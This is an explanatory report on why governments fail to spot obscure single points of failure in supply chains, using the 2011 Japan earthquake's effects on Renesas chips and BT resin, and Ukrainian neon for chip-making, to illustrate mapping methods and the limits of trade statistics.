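# Why governments repeatedly fail to notice obscure single points of failure

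## What a single point of failure is and how governments look for one

A single point of failure is a part whose loss stops the whole system because nothing can replace it in time. Engineers use the term for a pump without a spare or a server without a backup. In an industry or public service, it can be a factory, a mine or a small firm. Often few people outside its trade have heard of it, because its product is several manufacturing steps removed from what people buy.

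Governments do look for single points of failure. In July 2017 President Trump ordered a review of the supply chains behind the US armed forces, and asked in particular for single points of failure among the suppliers of suppliers. On 20 July 2026 he signed another order on much the same subject. The White House's *Securing America's Defense Supply Chains and Ensuring Domestic Acquisition of Critical Materials* (2026) gives the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to write a policy requiring contractors and subcontractors to trace critical supplies back to their raw materials. The Pentagon must then map the single points of failure that this tracing reveals. The 2026 order mainly targets material from hostile countries, but it also suggests that the first search missed a good deal.

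Officials use the term "single point of failure" loosely. CMS's *Understanding and avoiding Single Points of Failure (SPOF)* (2025), guidance from the US agency that runs Medicare, applies it to any hardware, software, vendor or service whose disruption could disrupt critical operations. In the stricter sense, a single point of failure is something whose failure stops the whole system and whose replacement would come too late.

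### A pencil factory

NCMA's *Supply Chain Mapping*, a column from an American association of contract managers, explains the problem with an invented pencil maker called Pretty Sharp. The company buys erasers, leads, wood, paint and ferrules (the metal bands that hold the erasers) from five firms, and is on good terms with all of them. The paint and eraser firms both buy their colouring from Problematic Pigment. When a fire destroys Problematic Pigment's only plant, the paint firm says it will take months to find another source, the eraser firm's weekly shipment does not arrive, and pencil production stops.

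A *tier* is a supplier's distance from a given buyer. The paint and eraser firms are the pencil factory's first-tier suppliers, and the pigment company is second-tier. For a school that buys the pencils, the pigment company is third-tier because the count starts from the school. Pretty Sharp knew its first tier well but did not know that two of the five firms relied on the same building.

That building was a single point of failure for Pretty Sharp. It may also have been a *chokepoint*, which is a stage of supply with so few producers or places that a stoppage, or a decision to withhold supply, affects most users. If rival pencil makers buy their pigment elsewhere, the fire harms only Pretty Sharp and government has no need to act, but if most of them buy from the same plant, schools run out of pencils.

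The pigment company was also not necessarily a *sole source*, meaning the only producer able to supply an item. The paint firm expected to find another one eventually, so others presumably existed. *Assessing and Strengthening the Manufacturing and Defense Industrial Base* (2018), the US Department of Defense (DoD) report that answered the 2017 order, calls a supplier a sole source if it alone is able to provide something, and a single source if it alone is qualified to, even though other vendors may exist. One of its examples of a single source is ammonium perchlorate, a chemical in military propellants, which has one American producer and several foreign ones. Confusingly, *2-20.3 Use of Single Suppliers*, from the US Postal Service's (USPS) purchasing rules, defines single sourcing as the buyer's own decision to use one supplier. The distinction affects the remedy, because a buyer who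 has merely chosen one supplier can turn to another, while a buyer facing a true sole source has to wait for someone to build a plant.

*Qualification*, the tests a new supplier's product must pass before a manufacturer will use it, lies between those extremes and often takes months. Pretty Sharp had worked with its paint firm on a signature glossy colour, so a new pigment would have to match the shade and presumably be safe for children to chew. For weapons, the tests can be so slow and expensive that they rule out an existing replacement, as DoD found with some Chinese chemicals used in munitions and missiles.

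*Substitutability* is a broader idea that covers how far and how fast users can switch to another producer or material. Pretty Sharp could sell pencils with uncoloured erasers next week if its customers would accept them, but it could not sell pencils without leads.

### When a stoppage becomes a shortage

How much harm the fire does depends on two lengths of time. Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues used both in a three-year project at the carmaker Ford, which they describe in *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2015). *Time to recover* is how long a supplier, or a replacement for it, needs to restore supply after a stoppage. *Time to survive* is how long users can keep working on stocks and alternatives after supply stops. A stoppage causes a shortage only when time to recover exceeds time to survive, and the shortage lasts for the difference.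 David Simchi-Levi, who devised the method, writes in The Conference Board's *Find the Weak Link in Your Supply Chain*, a reprint of a 2015 article, that a site exposes the firm to no risk if time to survive is longer.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose Pretty Sharp has three weeks of erasers in stock and the eraser firm has enough pigment to make two weeks' more. Erasers will then last five weeks and paint, counted the same way, eight. The factory needs both, so its time to survive is five weeks. Rebuilding the pigment plant would take forty weeks. Switching to another pigment maker would be quicker, taking four weeks to find one and agree terms, eight to qualify its colours and two to deliver. Time to recover is therefore fourteen weeks, and the factory stands idle for nine.

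| Situation | Time to survive | Time to recover | Shortage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As described | 5 weeks | 14 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Customers accept uncoloured erasers | 8 weeks | 14 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Ten more weeks of paint and erasers in stock | 15 weeks | 14 weeks | none |
| A second pigment maker already qualified | 5 weeks | 2 weeks | none |

The fire is the same in every row. One could also count the second pigment maker under time to survive, as an alternative already available, which is how the Ford model treats backup suppliers. The result is the same as long as the second maker is counted only once.

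The method's main weakness is that the figure for time to recover often comes from the supplier. Suppliers know that a manufacturer will not accept a long recovery time, and Simchi-Levi found that their estimates tend to be optimistic. If Problematic Pigment had promised to recover in four weeks, the calculation would have shown no danger, because Pretty Sharp could survive for five. Simchi-Levi's remedy was to calculate time to survive first, from the buyer's own records, and to question closely only the suppliers for whom it is short. If stocks will last a year, it hardly matters whether the supplier needs five weeks or seven to recover.

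Simchi-Levi and colleagues examined 4,534 sites in Ford's supply chain and found that 2,773 of them, about 61%, could stop for their full recovery time without reducing Ford's vehicle output. Stoppages at another 408 would have had a very high impact. The amount Ford spent at a site did not indicate which group it belonged to, and one of the exposures that purchasing staff had overlooked was a cheap sensor. So most dependencies are harmless, at least in one large, well-stocked company, and a government that tried to fix all of them would waste most of its money.

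In February 2020 Simchi-Levi and a colleague also used the two measures to estimate when typical companies would use up their stocks because of Covid-19, and predicted that factory shutdowns in the United States and Europe would peak in mid-March. Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026) cites press reports from the week of 16 March as confirmation. This support is weaker than it appears, because Purdue now employs Simchi-Levi and factories were also closing that week to protect workers from infection.

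### Four materials in a computer chip

Several of the best-documented cases come from chip-making. Manufacturers melt very pure silicon in a crucible made of high-purity quartz, much of which comes from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. They draw the melt into a single crystal and slice it into thin discs called wafers. The next stage is lithography, the printing of circuits with light. *Why there's a neon shortage* (Jones, 2022) describes how manufacturers coat the wafer with a light-sensitive layer, shine a deep-ultraviolet laser at it through a patterned mask, wash part of the layer away and etch the surface underneath. In the most advanced of these lasers, argon and fluorine produce the light, but more than 95% of the gas is neon, which has no real substitute. Ukraine was the leading supplier of neon until the 2022 invasion. Finally, manufacturers cut the wafer into chips and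 put each one in a package, which protects it and connects it to the rest of the device. The base of the package is a small layered board. Many of these boards have a stiff core of BT resin, a heat-resistant plastic that ran short after the 2011 earthquake in Japan. Build-up film, an insulating sheet from the Japanese food company Ajinomoto, separates the layers of fine wiring in the boards under powerful processors.

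The resin and the film end up in the finished product, but factories use up the neon and the quartz crucible while making it. The 2026 order could therefore miss the neon and the crucible, because it relies on a nested list of everything in a product, down to the raw materials. The White House definition does mention equipment as well as parts and materials. Whether it covers the gas inside a laser in a subcontractor's factory will depend on regulations that the Pentagon has yet to write.

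### Three ways of mapping supply

Officials who want to know what their country depends on usually use one of three kinds of information. Trade statistics are totals, by product and country, of the declarations that importers and exporters file with customs. In supplier surveys, firms report where they buy and what trouble they have had. Data companies also sell databases of who supplies whom, compiled from company disclosures, surveys, news articles and shipping records.

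The European Commission's industry department, DG GROW, uses all three methods. *DG GROW's Supply Chain Analytics Hub* (Arjona, Connell and colleagues, 2025) describes a screening of more than 5,000 imported products, a yearly survey of about 850 importers and exporters, and a simulation built on FactSet, a commercial database. The simulation tested how the effects of a Chinese ban on rare-earth exports would spread to four wind-turbine makers that together hold 90% of the EU market.

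Governments can screen trade data for single points of failure. *The EU's strategic dependencies unveiled*, by Arjona, Connell Garcia and Herghelegiu, first selects products that meet three conditions: most of the EU's imports from outside the bloc come from fewer than three countries, outside suppliers provide at least half of all imports, and those outside imports exceed the EU's total exports. It then ranks the products on these measures, keeps the top tenth and picks out those in sensitive areas such as health and energy, which leaves 204. Close to a fifth of these are in the group with the highest risk of what the Commission's economists call a single point of failure. That group includes antibiotics, vitamins, laptops and LED lights.

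The screening defines a single point of failure as a product for which one exporting country is central to many others and world production is probably concentrated in one country. Such a product may still come from many factories, as laptops do, so that losing any one of them would stop very little. The screening is useful for finding chokepoints between countries, where an export ban or a national lockdown would hurt, but it would miss a lone pigment plant inside a broad and varied product category.

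Surveys and databases give more detail about individual firms, but they also have gaps. *Uncovering the complexities of global value chains* (2026), a report from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, warns that databases built on company disclosures and surveys lean towards large, listed firms. They therefore tend to miss the small suppliers in question here. And surveys can collect only what firms know. Ford has up to ten tiers of suppliers between itself and its raw materials, and Simchi-Levi and colleagues report that carmakers know far less about the lower tiers than about the first.

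### Four states of knowledge

When a plant nobody in government has heard of halts an industry, people usually complain that officials failed to notice. That complaint can describe quite different situations, so it helps to ask who knew what before the stoppage.

A dependency may be *known to nobody*, even when firms' files together contain every fact needed to find it. The paint firm and the eraser firm each knew they bought from Problematic Pigment, but neither had reason to know about the other. Problematic Pigment knew it sold to both, but not that their products went into the same pencil. This is probably common. According to BIS, firms themselves often cannot see past their direct suppliers and customers, and policymakers see less.

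A single point of failure may also be *known only to specialists*. In 2017 a chip foundry changed hands, and its closure threatened the supply of a voltage control switch used in every US missile system. The switch maker, a fifth-tier supplier, warned its customer, who placed a last order to cover the time it would take to qualify a replacement. Nobody told the Pentagon until the chance to stockpile had passed. The order was supposed to last three to five years, but DoD reports that it turned out to be enough for only six months. People in the trade had noticed the problem and acted on it, but they badly overestimated the time to survive, and the department that stood to lose most had no say in the decision.

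A dependency is *known to officials* when a government office has it on record but the exposure is as large as before. For example, the only supplier of a strong polyester fibre for military tents closed during the 2018 assessment. The assessors recorded the loss, but the United States still had no maker whose fibre could meet the military specification.

The last state is *known and acted on*. Under the shortage rule, a single point of failure reaches this state only when somebody has lengthened the time to survive or shortened the time to recover. A report or a working group does neither. DoD had one qualified source for a treated carbon used in 72 kinds of protective filtration system, and it used its powers under the Defense Production Act, a law for supporting essential industries, to set up another. One German company makes the special glass used in night-vision equipment, and DoD keeps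 a buffer stock of it. The stock lengthens the time to survive but does not help establish a second supplier.

"Failing to notice" can mean any of the first three states, and each calls for a different response. If nobody knows about the single point of failure, somebody has to look for it. If only specialists know, they need a reason to tell the government and an office that will listen. If officials already know, more mapping will add little, because they lack the money, the authority or the will to use them. Inaction can also be reasonable, for example when an official knows that stocks will last longer than the repair takes.

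Awareness of a dependency can also fade. Research into using less neon surged after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but by Jones's account the alarm faded as political tensions eased, and buyers returned to the cheaper Ukrainian gas. The resin, neon, film and quartz cases therefore each need a date as well as a place on the scale. The fairest date is the day before the trouble began, because afterwards almost any dependency looks obvious and somebody can usually find an old memo that mentions it.

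## How supply narrows below the first tier: the 2011 Japan earthquake

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and a tsunami struck north-eastern Japan. The earthquake wrecked the Naka plant of Renesas Electronics, which made microcontrollers, the small chips that run cars' electronic control systems. These systems manage functions such as fuel injection. Toyota had seemingly become less dependent on one first-tier supplier, Denso, by cutting its share of Toyota's electronic control systems from 74% in 1992 to 43.6% by 2007. *Implications of the Tohoku earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism* (Matsuo, 2015) reports that the disaster revealed that all of Toyota's suppliers of these systems bought the same microcontrollers from Naka. Honda's three suppliers of electronic systems also used chips from Naka.

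Other companies made similar discoveries. Large companies had spread their orders among more suppliers after an earlier earthquake in Niigata, but those suppliers bought their own parts from a small number of firms, according to *Japan's Recovery from a Spatial Economics Perspective*, a 2011 article from the Japanese policy institute RIETI.

### Two suppliers and one plant

To illustrate how much protection a buyer loses this way, suppose it has two suppliers, each with a 2% chance in any year of a long stoppage from causes of its own. If those causes are independent, the chance that both suppliers fail in the same year is 2% × 2% = 0.04%, or one year in 2,500.

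Now suppose that both suppliers need resin from one plant, which also has a 2% yearly chance of stopping. Both suppliers stop whenever the plant does, so they fail together in at least one year in fifty. Adding the small chance that both fail independently while the plant is running gives 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0004, or 2.04%.

| Number of suppliers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if they share the resin plant |
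| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 3.96% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 2.04% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 2.001% |

A buyer who does not know about the resin plant will underestimate the danger about fiftyfold, and paying for a third supplier will hardly help. Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*, in which supposedly independent safeguards fail at the same time from a shared cause. An earthquake can also be the shared cause if it reaches two resin makers' separate factories.

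### Why the lower tiers narrow

Fujimoto (2019), in *Conclusion and Practical Implications*, describes the supply chain of the Japanese car industry as a diamond. Supply widens below the carmaker and then narrows to a single critical supplier in a lower tier. Some Japanese accounts call this shape a barrel. The traditional picture is a pyramid, with the carmaker at the top and more firms in each tier below.

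Economies of scale are one cause. Fujimoto, an economist at the University of Tokyo, points out that when a part needs expensive special equipment, even the smallest economical plant may be able to make more than the market needs. A second plant would then leave both half idle. If the part is also small and valuable, such as a chip, it costs little to ship, so one factory can serve distant customers. RIETI's article adds that a larger plant has lower costs, so it can charge less and attract more buyers, and the extra orders lower its costs further. Spreading production over several sites would make supply steadier for the whole industry, but the company that does so bears the cost of losing economies of scale.

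Proprietary know-how also keeps rivals out. A supplier often wins orders because of its special process, so it has little reason to teach that process to anyone else. Even a willing supplier may struggle to transfer the knowledge. Fujimoto explains that engineers in a chemical plant control reactions only indirectly, through temperature, pressure and timing, and must adjust the recipe to each piece of equipment. Suppliers can also be hard to replace without a secret recipe. Hamaguchi, in *Impact of the Great East Japan Earthquake on Local Industries*, surveyed factories in six affected prefectures and found that their products were not highly specialised, but customers still could not easily replace them because they relied on the factories for service and maintenance.

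Qualification requirements narrow the choice of supplier further. Matsuo reports that Denso allows about one defect per million car chips, compared with about 200 per million for consumer electronics, and requires the chips to last twenty years. Buyers certify each production line, and Renesas cannot easily change its equipment or process afterward. Buyers also write their own software for each chip. Chips from two makers may carry out the same instructions but respond at different speeds, so engineers would have to retune the system before the car is safe to drive. Matsuo concludes that a buyer could not justify paying to do all this for a second supplier.

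He also thinks that few companies could meet the quality standard. Two that probably could, NEC Electronics and Renesas Technology, merged in April 2010 to form Renesas Electronics, eleven months before the earthquake. The merged company made wafers at ten sites in Japan, but the sites had come from three parent companies and used different processes, so one could not simply take over another's work.

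Competing suppliers do not normally see one another's purchases. Each of Honda's three suppliers could know that it depended on Renesas's Naka plant without knowing that the other two did. Toyota kept track of its suppliers only to the second tier, while Renesas could be in the fourth or fifth.

### Packaging resin

BT (bismaleimide-triazine) resin is the heat-resistant core of the boards, called substrates, under many phone and memory chips. Mitsubishi Gas Chemical, which invented the resin, made it in Fukushima prefecture. On 14 March 2011 the company told customers it was suspending supply and refusing new orders while it checked its facilities and stocks.

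Reports at the time differed on how much of the market had stopped. Liu (2011), in *Smart-Phone Suppliers Facing Threat in Disruption of Supply Chain*, gave Mitsubishi Gas Chemical 50% of the world market and Hitachi Chemical, which also had major plants in the stricken area, another 40%. TrendForce's *DRAM supply chain were affected; manufacturers with abundant raw materials will* (2011) put their combined share at over 80%, but counted only the resin used by companies that assemble memory modules. These figures are compatible. eeNews Europe's *BT resin in full production in May, says maker* described Mitsubishi Gas Chemical alone as "thought to be a near monopoly" in material for tablet chips, which does not fit a 50% share unless tablet chips used a narrower range of materials than the market as a whole. Neither firm was strictly a sole source, but together they were a chokepoint because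 they supplied most of the resin, were in the same earthquake zone and, according to Liu, had no plants outside Japan.

Two of Taiwan's leading substrate makers had little stock. Kinsus had enough for a month and Unimicron had enough for two weeks. Liu reported that Apple, Nokia, HTC and Samsung might have to stop shipping smartphones if the suspension lasted longer than a month.

Mitsubishi Gas Chemical planned to restart in stages. Evertiq's *MGC starts full production of BT materials in May* quotes the company's aim of restoring a quarter of normal output in April, mainly for mobile devices, and meeting pre-earthquake demand from the beginning of May. Full output would return about seven weeks after the earthquake, roughly five weeks after Unimicron's stock alone would have run out. April's partial output filled some of that gap, and stocks of finished substrates and chips further along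 the chain would have filled more.

eeNews Europe expected only a minor effect on phone and tablet chips. Substrate makers also told Lee, in *Major BT resin producers recovering from Japan earthquake, say IC substrate makers*, that both resin producers were recovering faster than expected. So the halt in smartphone shipments probably did not come, though these are forecasts and trade comments from the spring, and a later count of lost shipments would be better evidence.

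Specialists must have known about this dependency before the earthquake, since Liu could report both producers' market shares and two customers' stocks only four days after it. The chip industry had also been through something very similar on 4 July 1993, when an explosion stopped a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, in western Japan, that made epoxy resin for the plastic casing around chips. In *Explosion of a DMSO recovery drum caused due to foreign material contamination*, an entry in a Japanese database of industrial failures, Wakakura and Tamura suspect that a valve leaked other chemicals into a tank of used solvent. The solvent began to decompose and heated up, and the blast killed one person and injured three.

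Sumitomo's Niihama plant supplied more than half of the semiconductor industry's resin at the time of the 1993 explosion. The Los Angeles Times article *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted* reports that the prospect of a shortage raised the price of memory chips for personal computers. Sumitomo then resumed production, which the American industry association said would avert the shortage. Computer makers therefore paid more for memory chips even though the resin did not run out. Anyone following the trade had eighteen years between the explosion and the 2011 earthquake to ask where the other packaging resins came from.

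### Renesas and the carmakers

The chip stoppage lasted much longer. At Naka, walls and ceilings collapsed, and hundreds of precision machines were damaged or destroyed. Renesas had 44% of the world market for car microcontrollers, and Naka alone accounted for 20%. *After the Quake, an Outsized Hit to the Japanese Economy* (Kordunsky, 2017) puts the typical price of these chips at about a dollar each, but a car needed fifty or more.

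Naka was not the only source of microcontrollers for cars, since other chip companies made them too. But carmakers could not quickly switch to another chip in a car already designed around Naka's, because of the certification and the software. Renesas first expected the restart of mass production to take six months. Carmakers, equipment makers and construction firms sent up to 2,500 people a day to help, working around the clock, and the plant restarted on 1 June, after less than three months. Because a chip took two months to make, Naka could not ship new chips until August.

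Toyota's own assembly plants had mostly escaped damage, but its immediate problem was not knowing which parts it would run out of. It took a week to list 500 hard-to-get parts from 200 locations. The list was down to 150 parts in April and 30 in May. Toyota closed all its Japanese plants for two weeks, restarted three hybrid models on 28 March and had every plant running at half capacity from 18 April. In late April it expected to return to normal in November or December, but by 11 May it had brought that forward to June. Matsuo's figures for cars built in Japan show the recovery relative to the same months of 2010.

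| 2011 | Toyota | Honda | Nissan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | −62.7% | −62.9% | −52.4% |
| April | −78.4% | −81.0% | −48.7% |
| May | −54.4% | −53.4% | +0.8% |
| June | −15.9% | −50.6% | +1.9% |
| July | −12.5% | −18.5% | +15.3% |
| August | +11.9% | −17.2% | −2.5% |

Matsuo suggests that reliance on Naka may explain why Toyota and Honda took longer to recover than Nissan. It can explain only part of Toyota's lost production, because Toyota was also short of hundreds of other parts. Toyota's output was close to normal in June and July, before Naka had shipped any new chips, so Naka was not the only thing holding it back. In June, Renesas's other factories and outside manufacturers were supplying only a tenth of Naka's usual output, so stocks along the supply chain presumably covered much of the gap. Toyota later made up some of the lost production, and in October it built a third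 more cars in Japan than a year earlier.

METI's *The global supply-chain originating from Japan*, part of the economy ministry's 2011 white paper, estimates that before the earthquake Japanese makers of cars and car parts held only about eleven days' worth of materials and unfinished goods and six days' worth of finished products. No other major manufacturing industry in its comparison held so little. According to RIETI's article, plants farther from Japan kept larger stocks of parts, so the sharpest fall in car production came after one month in the Chinese province of Guangdong and after two months in Thailand.

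On the available evidence, only specialists knew about the dependence on Naka before the 2011 earthquake. Matsuo finds it "difficult to imagine" that nobody at Toyota knew, and reasonable to assume that Denso did. This is an inference by a researcher who had advised Renesas and its predecessors for ten years and had little information from Toyota's side. It is plausible, because Renesas was a well-known company and its customers had certified the production lines themselves. Officials had less reason to know about the particular plant, but they had a recent example of the problem. In 2007 an earthquake stopped a factory in Niigata belonging to Riken, which made at least half of Japan's piston rings, and Toyota suspended all its domestic plants for three days. METI cites the Riken stoppage as a precedent, but did so only after the 2011 earthquake had made the comparison obvious.

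Toyota also had reason to think it could tolerate such dependencies. In 1997 a fire stopped an Aisin Seiki factory that made 80 to 90% of several of Toyota's brake parts. Other suppliers began making the parts from the original drawings, and Toyota was nearly back to normal within six days. One Toyota official said, "We relearned that our system works," and the company decided that a permanent second supplier would cost too much.

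The lesson applied to machined metal parts, which a skilled worker can reproduce with a drawing and a general-purpose machine, but not to microcontrollers. Chip production needs alignment finer than a thousandth of a millimetre, so engineers have to readjust a chip's pattern when they move production to different equipment. Renesas eventually moved about half of Naka's products to other sites, according to Fujimoto, but this took far longer than six days.

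### How far the damage spread

Car production shows what happened at a few large companies. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) measured how the shock spread through the wider Japanese economy. They used records from Tokyo Shoko Research, a credit-reporting company to which firms report up to 24 suppliers and 24 customers. To trace the connections of companies with thousands of partners, the researchers also used the lists of firms that named those companies. Their sample had about 750,000 firms with sales figures for the years before and after the earthquake.

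The researchers identified almost 21,000 firms with headquarters in the 41 worst-hit municipalities, then counted how many links separated every other firm from that group. A direct customer is one link away, and a customer's customer is two. They left out all other firms based in the four stricken prefectures, because damaged roads and buildings might have hurt them directly. Among the remaining firms, they compared the sales growth of those one to four links away with that of firms in the same industry and prefecture that were at least five links away.

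In the year after the earthquake, growth was 3.8 percentage points lower among direct customers of disaster-area firms and 3.1 points lower among their direct suppliers. Growth was also lower among firms with only indirect ties, by 2.8 points for customers' customers, 2.1 points for suppliers' suppliers, and 2.1 points for firms four links downstream. In the year before the earthquake, growth had not differed significantly between the groups.

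The power shortage after the Fukushima nuclear accident is unlikely to explain the effect, because Carvalho and colleagues found a similar pattern in western Japan, which runs on a different electrical frequency from the east and had no comparable shortage. When they replaced the real supply links with random ones, the effect almost disappeared. A more serious weakness is that the data give only the location of a firm's headquarters, so some firms that appear to be outside the disaster area may have had factories in it. Restricting the comparison to single-plant firms reduced the effect on both direct customers and direct suppliers to 2.3 points, which is still substantial.

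Using an economic model, the researchers estimate that the disaster lowered Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year, compared with 0.21 if there had been no supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country. The four prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output, so an official who judged the danger by the region's size would have badly underestimated it. These results do not show how many of the links were single points of failure. They are averages over ordinary trading relationships, and the model's estimates imply that firms could partly substitute one input for another over the year. Suppliers' losses also came from lost customers rather than missing parts.

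### What companies changed

After the earthquake, Toyota built a database called RESCUE, which came to cover about 13,000 suppliers and 30,000 sites in Japan. Toyota has only about 400 first-tier suppliers there, so most of the companies had no contract with it and gave their information voluntarily. Toyota promised not to use the data in price negotiations. Many of the lower-tier firms had not known that their products went into Toyota's cars. The early version covered only Japan, so it was little help when floods stopped suppliers in Thailand that autumn.

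RESCUE only makes dependencies visible. Renesas tried to shorten its time to recover and lengthen its customers' time to survive. It aimed to restart within a month of a similar earthquake, strengthened its buildings and looked for second production sites. Until it could meet that target, it urged customers to hold three and a half to four and a half months of chips. Second sites were expensive for a company that had lost more than a billion dollars a year for three years and sold about 100,000 different products. In December 2012 a government-backed fund agreed to take a 69% stake in Renesas, and Toyota, Nissan and other customers agreed to buy small stakes.

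Mitsubishi Gas Chemical set up a second plant for BT materials in Thailand as part of its plan to maintain supply in a disaster. The company's *Completion of Construction to Expand Production Capacity* (2022) announced an expansion there. Having a second plant reduces the danger from a single earthquake, but buyers still depend on the same company and its recipe.

Kawakubo and Suzuki (2022), in *Supply Chain Dynamics and Resilience of the Economy during a Crisis*, tracked buyers elsewhere in Japan that had used suppliers in the disaster area. After the earthquake, these buyers took on more suppliers outside the area, but their supply chains became more geographically concentrated. A disaster where those suppliers cluster could therefore stop several of them at once.

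## Why trade statistics hide critical inputs: neon from Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, stopped producing neon. They had supplied 45–54% of the world's neon for chip-making, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Neon had been crossing borders for decades, so customs offices had records of it, but an official searching those records for the dependency would probably have missed it.

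### A by-product of Soviet steel

Only 0.0018% of air is neon, so collecting one cubic metre means processing at least 55,000 cubic metres of air. Nobody does this for neon alone. Neon is a *by-product* of the air separation plants beside steelworks, which supply the huge amounts of oxygen that steelmaking needs. These plants cool air until it liquefies, then separate the gases by boiling point. *Rare Gases (Krypton, Neon, Xenon)* (2022), a briefing from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains that neon comes off with the nitrogen, in a crude mixture with helium that is typically about half neon. A separate plant then purifies the neon to more than 99.999% for use in lasers.

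*Edelgase* (Elsner 2018), a study for the German government's raw-materials agency, traces Ukraine's position in the neon market to Soviet plans for laser weapons. In the 1980s the Soviet Union expected to need neon for lasers that could shoot down missiles and satellites, so it equipped all its larger air separation plants to collect the gas. After the Soviet collapse, the world produced 500–600 million litres of crude neon a year but needed only about 300 million. Until 2012, operators released most of the crude gas into the air. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Crisis in Ukraine Spells More Trouble for Semiconductor Supply* adds that newer steelworks elsewhere left out the collecting equipment because it was unprofitable. Buyers came to rely on a few companies that purified the gas, and one of them, Iceblick in Odessa, had 70% of the world neon market in 2007.

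A higher neon price does not lead anyone to make more steel. An air separation plant producing 1,000 tonnes of oxygen a day, about the smallest that can collect neon profitably, can yield at most 23,000 cubic metres of neon a year. At the long-standing wholesale price of about ten US cents a litre, that is worth $2.3 million, which is very little to a steelworks. Electronics360's *Neon Gas Skyrockets* (2015), a trade news article, quotes consultants who say that adding rare-gas equipment to a large oxygen plant costs millions of dollars. They advise installing it during construction, so a price rise that lasts a year comes too late to influence most plants.

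Neon supply responds to price when operators are wasting neon or have idle equipment, but only up to the limit set by oxygen production. Supply can also fall for reasons unrelated to neon. *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors* (DeCarlo and Goodman, 2022), a briefing by staff of the US International Trade Commission, describes how China closed steel mills before the 2022 Winter Olympics, partly to reduce pollution, which reportedly tripled the price of neon.

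### The first shortage

DeCarlo and Goodman link the first neon shortage to Russia's occupation of Crimea in 2014, after which prices reportedly rose by more than 600%. Elsner's fuller explanation also accounts for the 2015 price peak. Old air separation plants had been closing for years, and Eastern European steelmakers were cutting production. In mid-2014, unrest in Ukraine shut a plant that had supplied 8% of the world's crude neon. Later that year a dispute broke out inside Iceblick, and a new owner tried to impose extreme prices. The company's president, who had all the contacts with suppliers and customers, left and founded Cryoin. Chipmakers panicked and bid against one another.

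Estimates of the price rise vary widely. Elsner reports wholesale prices of up to $3 a litre in 2015, thirty times the old level, while Electronics360 reports a sixfold rise, from about $1,000 to $6,000 for a 6,000-litre bottle. *Noble gases and the shock of war* (2023), an article published by the optics society SPIE, gives 60%, which looks like an error for 600%. Suppliers sell most neon under confidential contracts, so outsiders cannot easily check these figures.

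Industry analysts did warn about the dependency. In September 2015, Electronics360 pointed out that most of the world's neon came from Ukraine and quoted an analyst who thought Chinese producers might not be ready to compete until 2018 or later. The following April, a press release from the market research firm TECHCET, *Update on Neon shortage 2016, highlighted at the Critical Materials Conference* (2016), predicted shortages late that year.

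That forecast was wrong. Producers in Russia, Ukraine and China had restarted idle plants, and by mid-2016 world output had risen more than 40% in a year. Laser makers had cut neon use by 25–70% by changing software and recycling the gas. By September 2017 the price was eight cents a litre, lower than before the crisis. Buyers who had ignored the warning lost nothing that year, and cheap neon again weakened the case for paying for another source.

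Some diversification did last. China added a lot of capacity, and Ukraine lost about 20% of the world market. The gas company Linde announced an expansion in Texas that would add 40 million litres a year. SPIE describes this as a $250 million investment made in 2016, but DeCarlo and Goodman found its status unclear in 2022. American chipmakers still imported nearly all their purest neon from Ukraine.

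### One code for four gases

An official following up the 2015 warnings would have started with the *HS code*, the number customs offices use to record a traded good in the international Harmonized System. Neon falls under 2804.29, "rare gases other than argon", together with helium, krypton and xenon. The EU adds two digits to separate out helium, but its code 2804 29 90 still combines neon, krypton and xenon. According to Elsner, only Bahrain, Qatar, Panama and South Korea record neon separately. The EU's code also covers both crude and purified gas, and even South Korea's neon code doesn't separate out laser-grade gas.

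Suppose a country imports €1 million of laser-grade neon, all from Ukraine, and €1 million of ordinary neon, all from China. It also buys €8 million of other rare gases, half from the United States and half from Qatar. The usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of each supplying country's share. It equals 1 when everything comes from one country.

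| What the official can see | Ukraine's share | Concentration index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laser-grade neon | 100% | 1.00 |
| All neon | 50% | 0.50 |
| Everything under code 2804.29 | 10% | 0.34 |

The country depends on Ukraine just as much in every row.

The countries named in trade data can also mislead. South Korea's records show past imports of neon from Hong Kong, Japan and Thailand. None of these appears in Elsner's incomplete list of places that produce or purify neon, so traders presumably shipped it through them. Ukraine's own export figures list Moldova as a main destination, alongside the United States and the chip-making countries of Asia. Even a correct country of origin would not show which company purified the gas or where the crude neon came from. Ingas, for example, used crude neon from Russian steelworks, so its customers depended on both Ukraine and Russia, two countries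 hostile to each other.

The 2015 price rise was visible in the trade data but looked much smaller there. According to DeCarlo and Goodman's figures, the average value of Ukraine's exports under 2804.29 rose from $51 per cubic metre in 2014 to $174 in 2015. That is a little more than threefold, while even the lower estimates for neon alone were sixfold. Long-term contracts and the other gases in the code may each explain part of the gap. By 2021 the average had reached $228, higher than in the crisis year, but nobody could tell from the code which gas was responsible.

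### The European Commission's screening

The European Commission's *Strategic dependencies and capacities* (May 2021) reported a screening of more than 5,000 six-digit HS codes. The Commission would have preferred eight- to ten-digit codes, but comparable data at that level do not exist for all countries. The screening used the same three conditions as the later one that found 204 products: imports from outside the EU had to come from few suppliers, make up most of all imports, and be worth more than EU exports. The first condition required a concentration index above 0.4, equivalent to fewer than two and a half equal-sized suppliers.

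About 390 products met all three criteria, and 137 of them were in sensitive areas such as health, energy and digital technology. Those 137 accounted for about 6% of the value of EU goods imports. The Commission then singled out 34 as more vulnerable, because few countries outside the EU exported them and because import and export prices differed by at least 30%, a sign that European producers made something different. Jurzyca (2021), a member of the European Parliament, asked for the full list in a written question, *List of 34 particularly vulnerable products*, because the document gave only a few examples.

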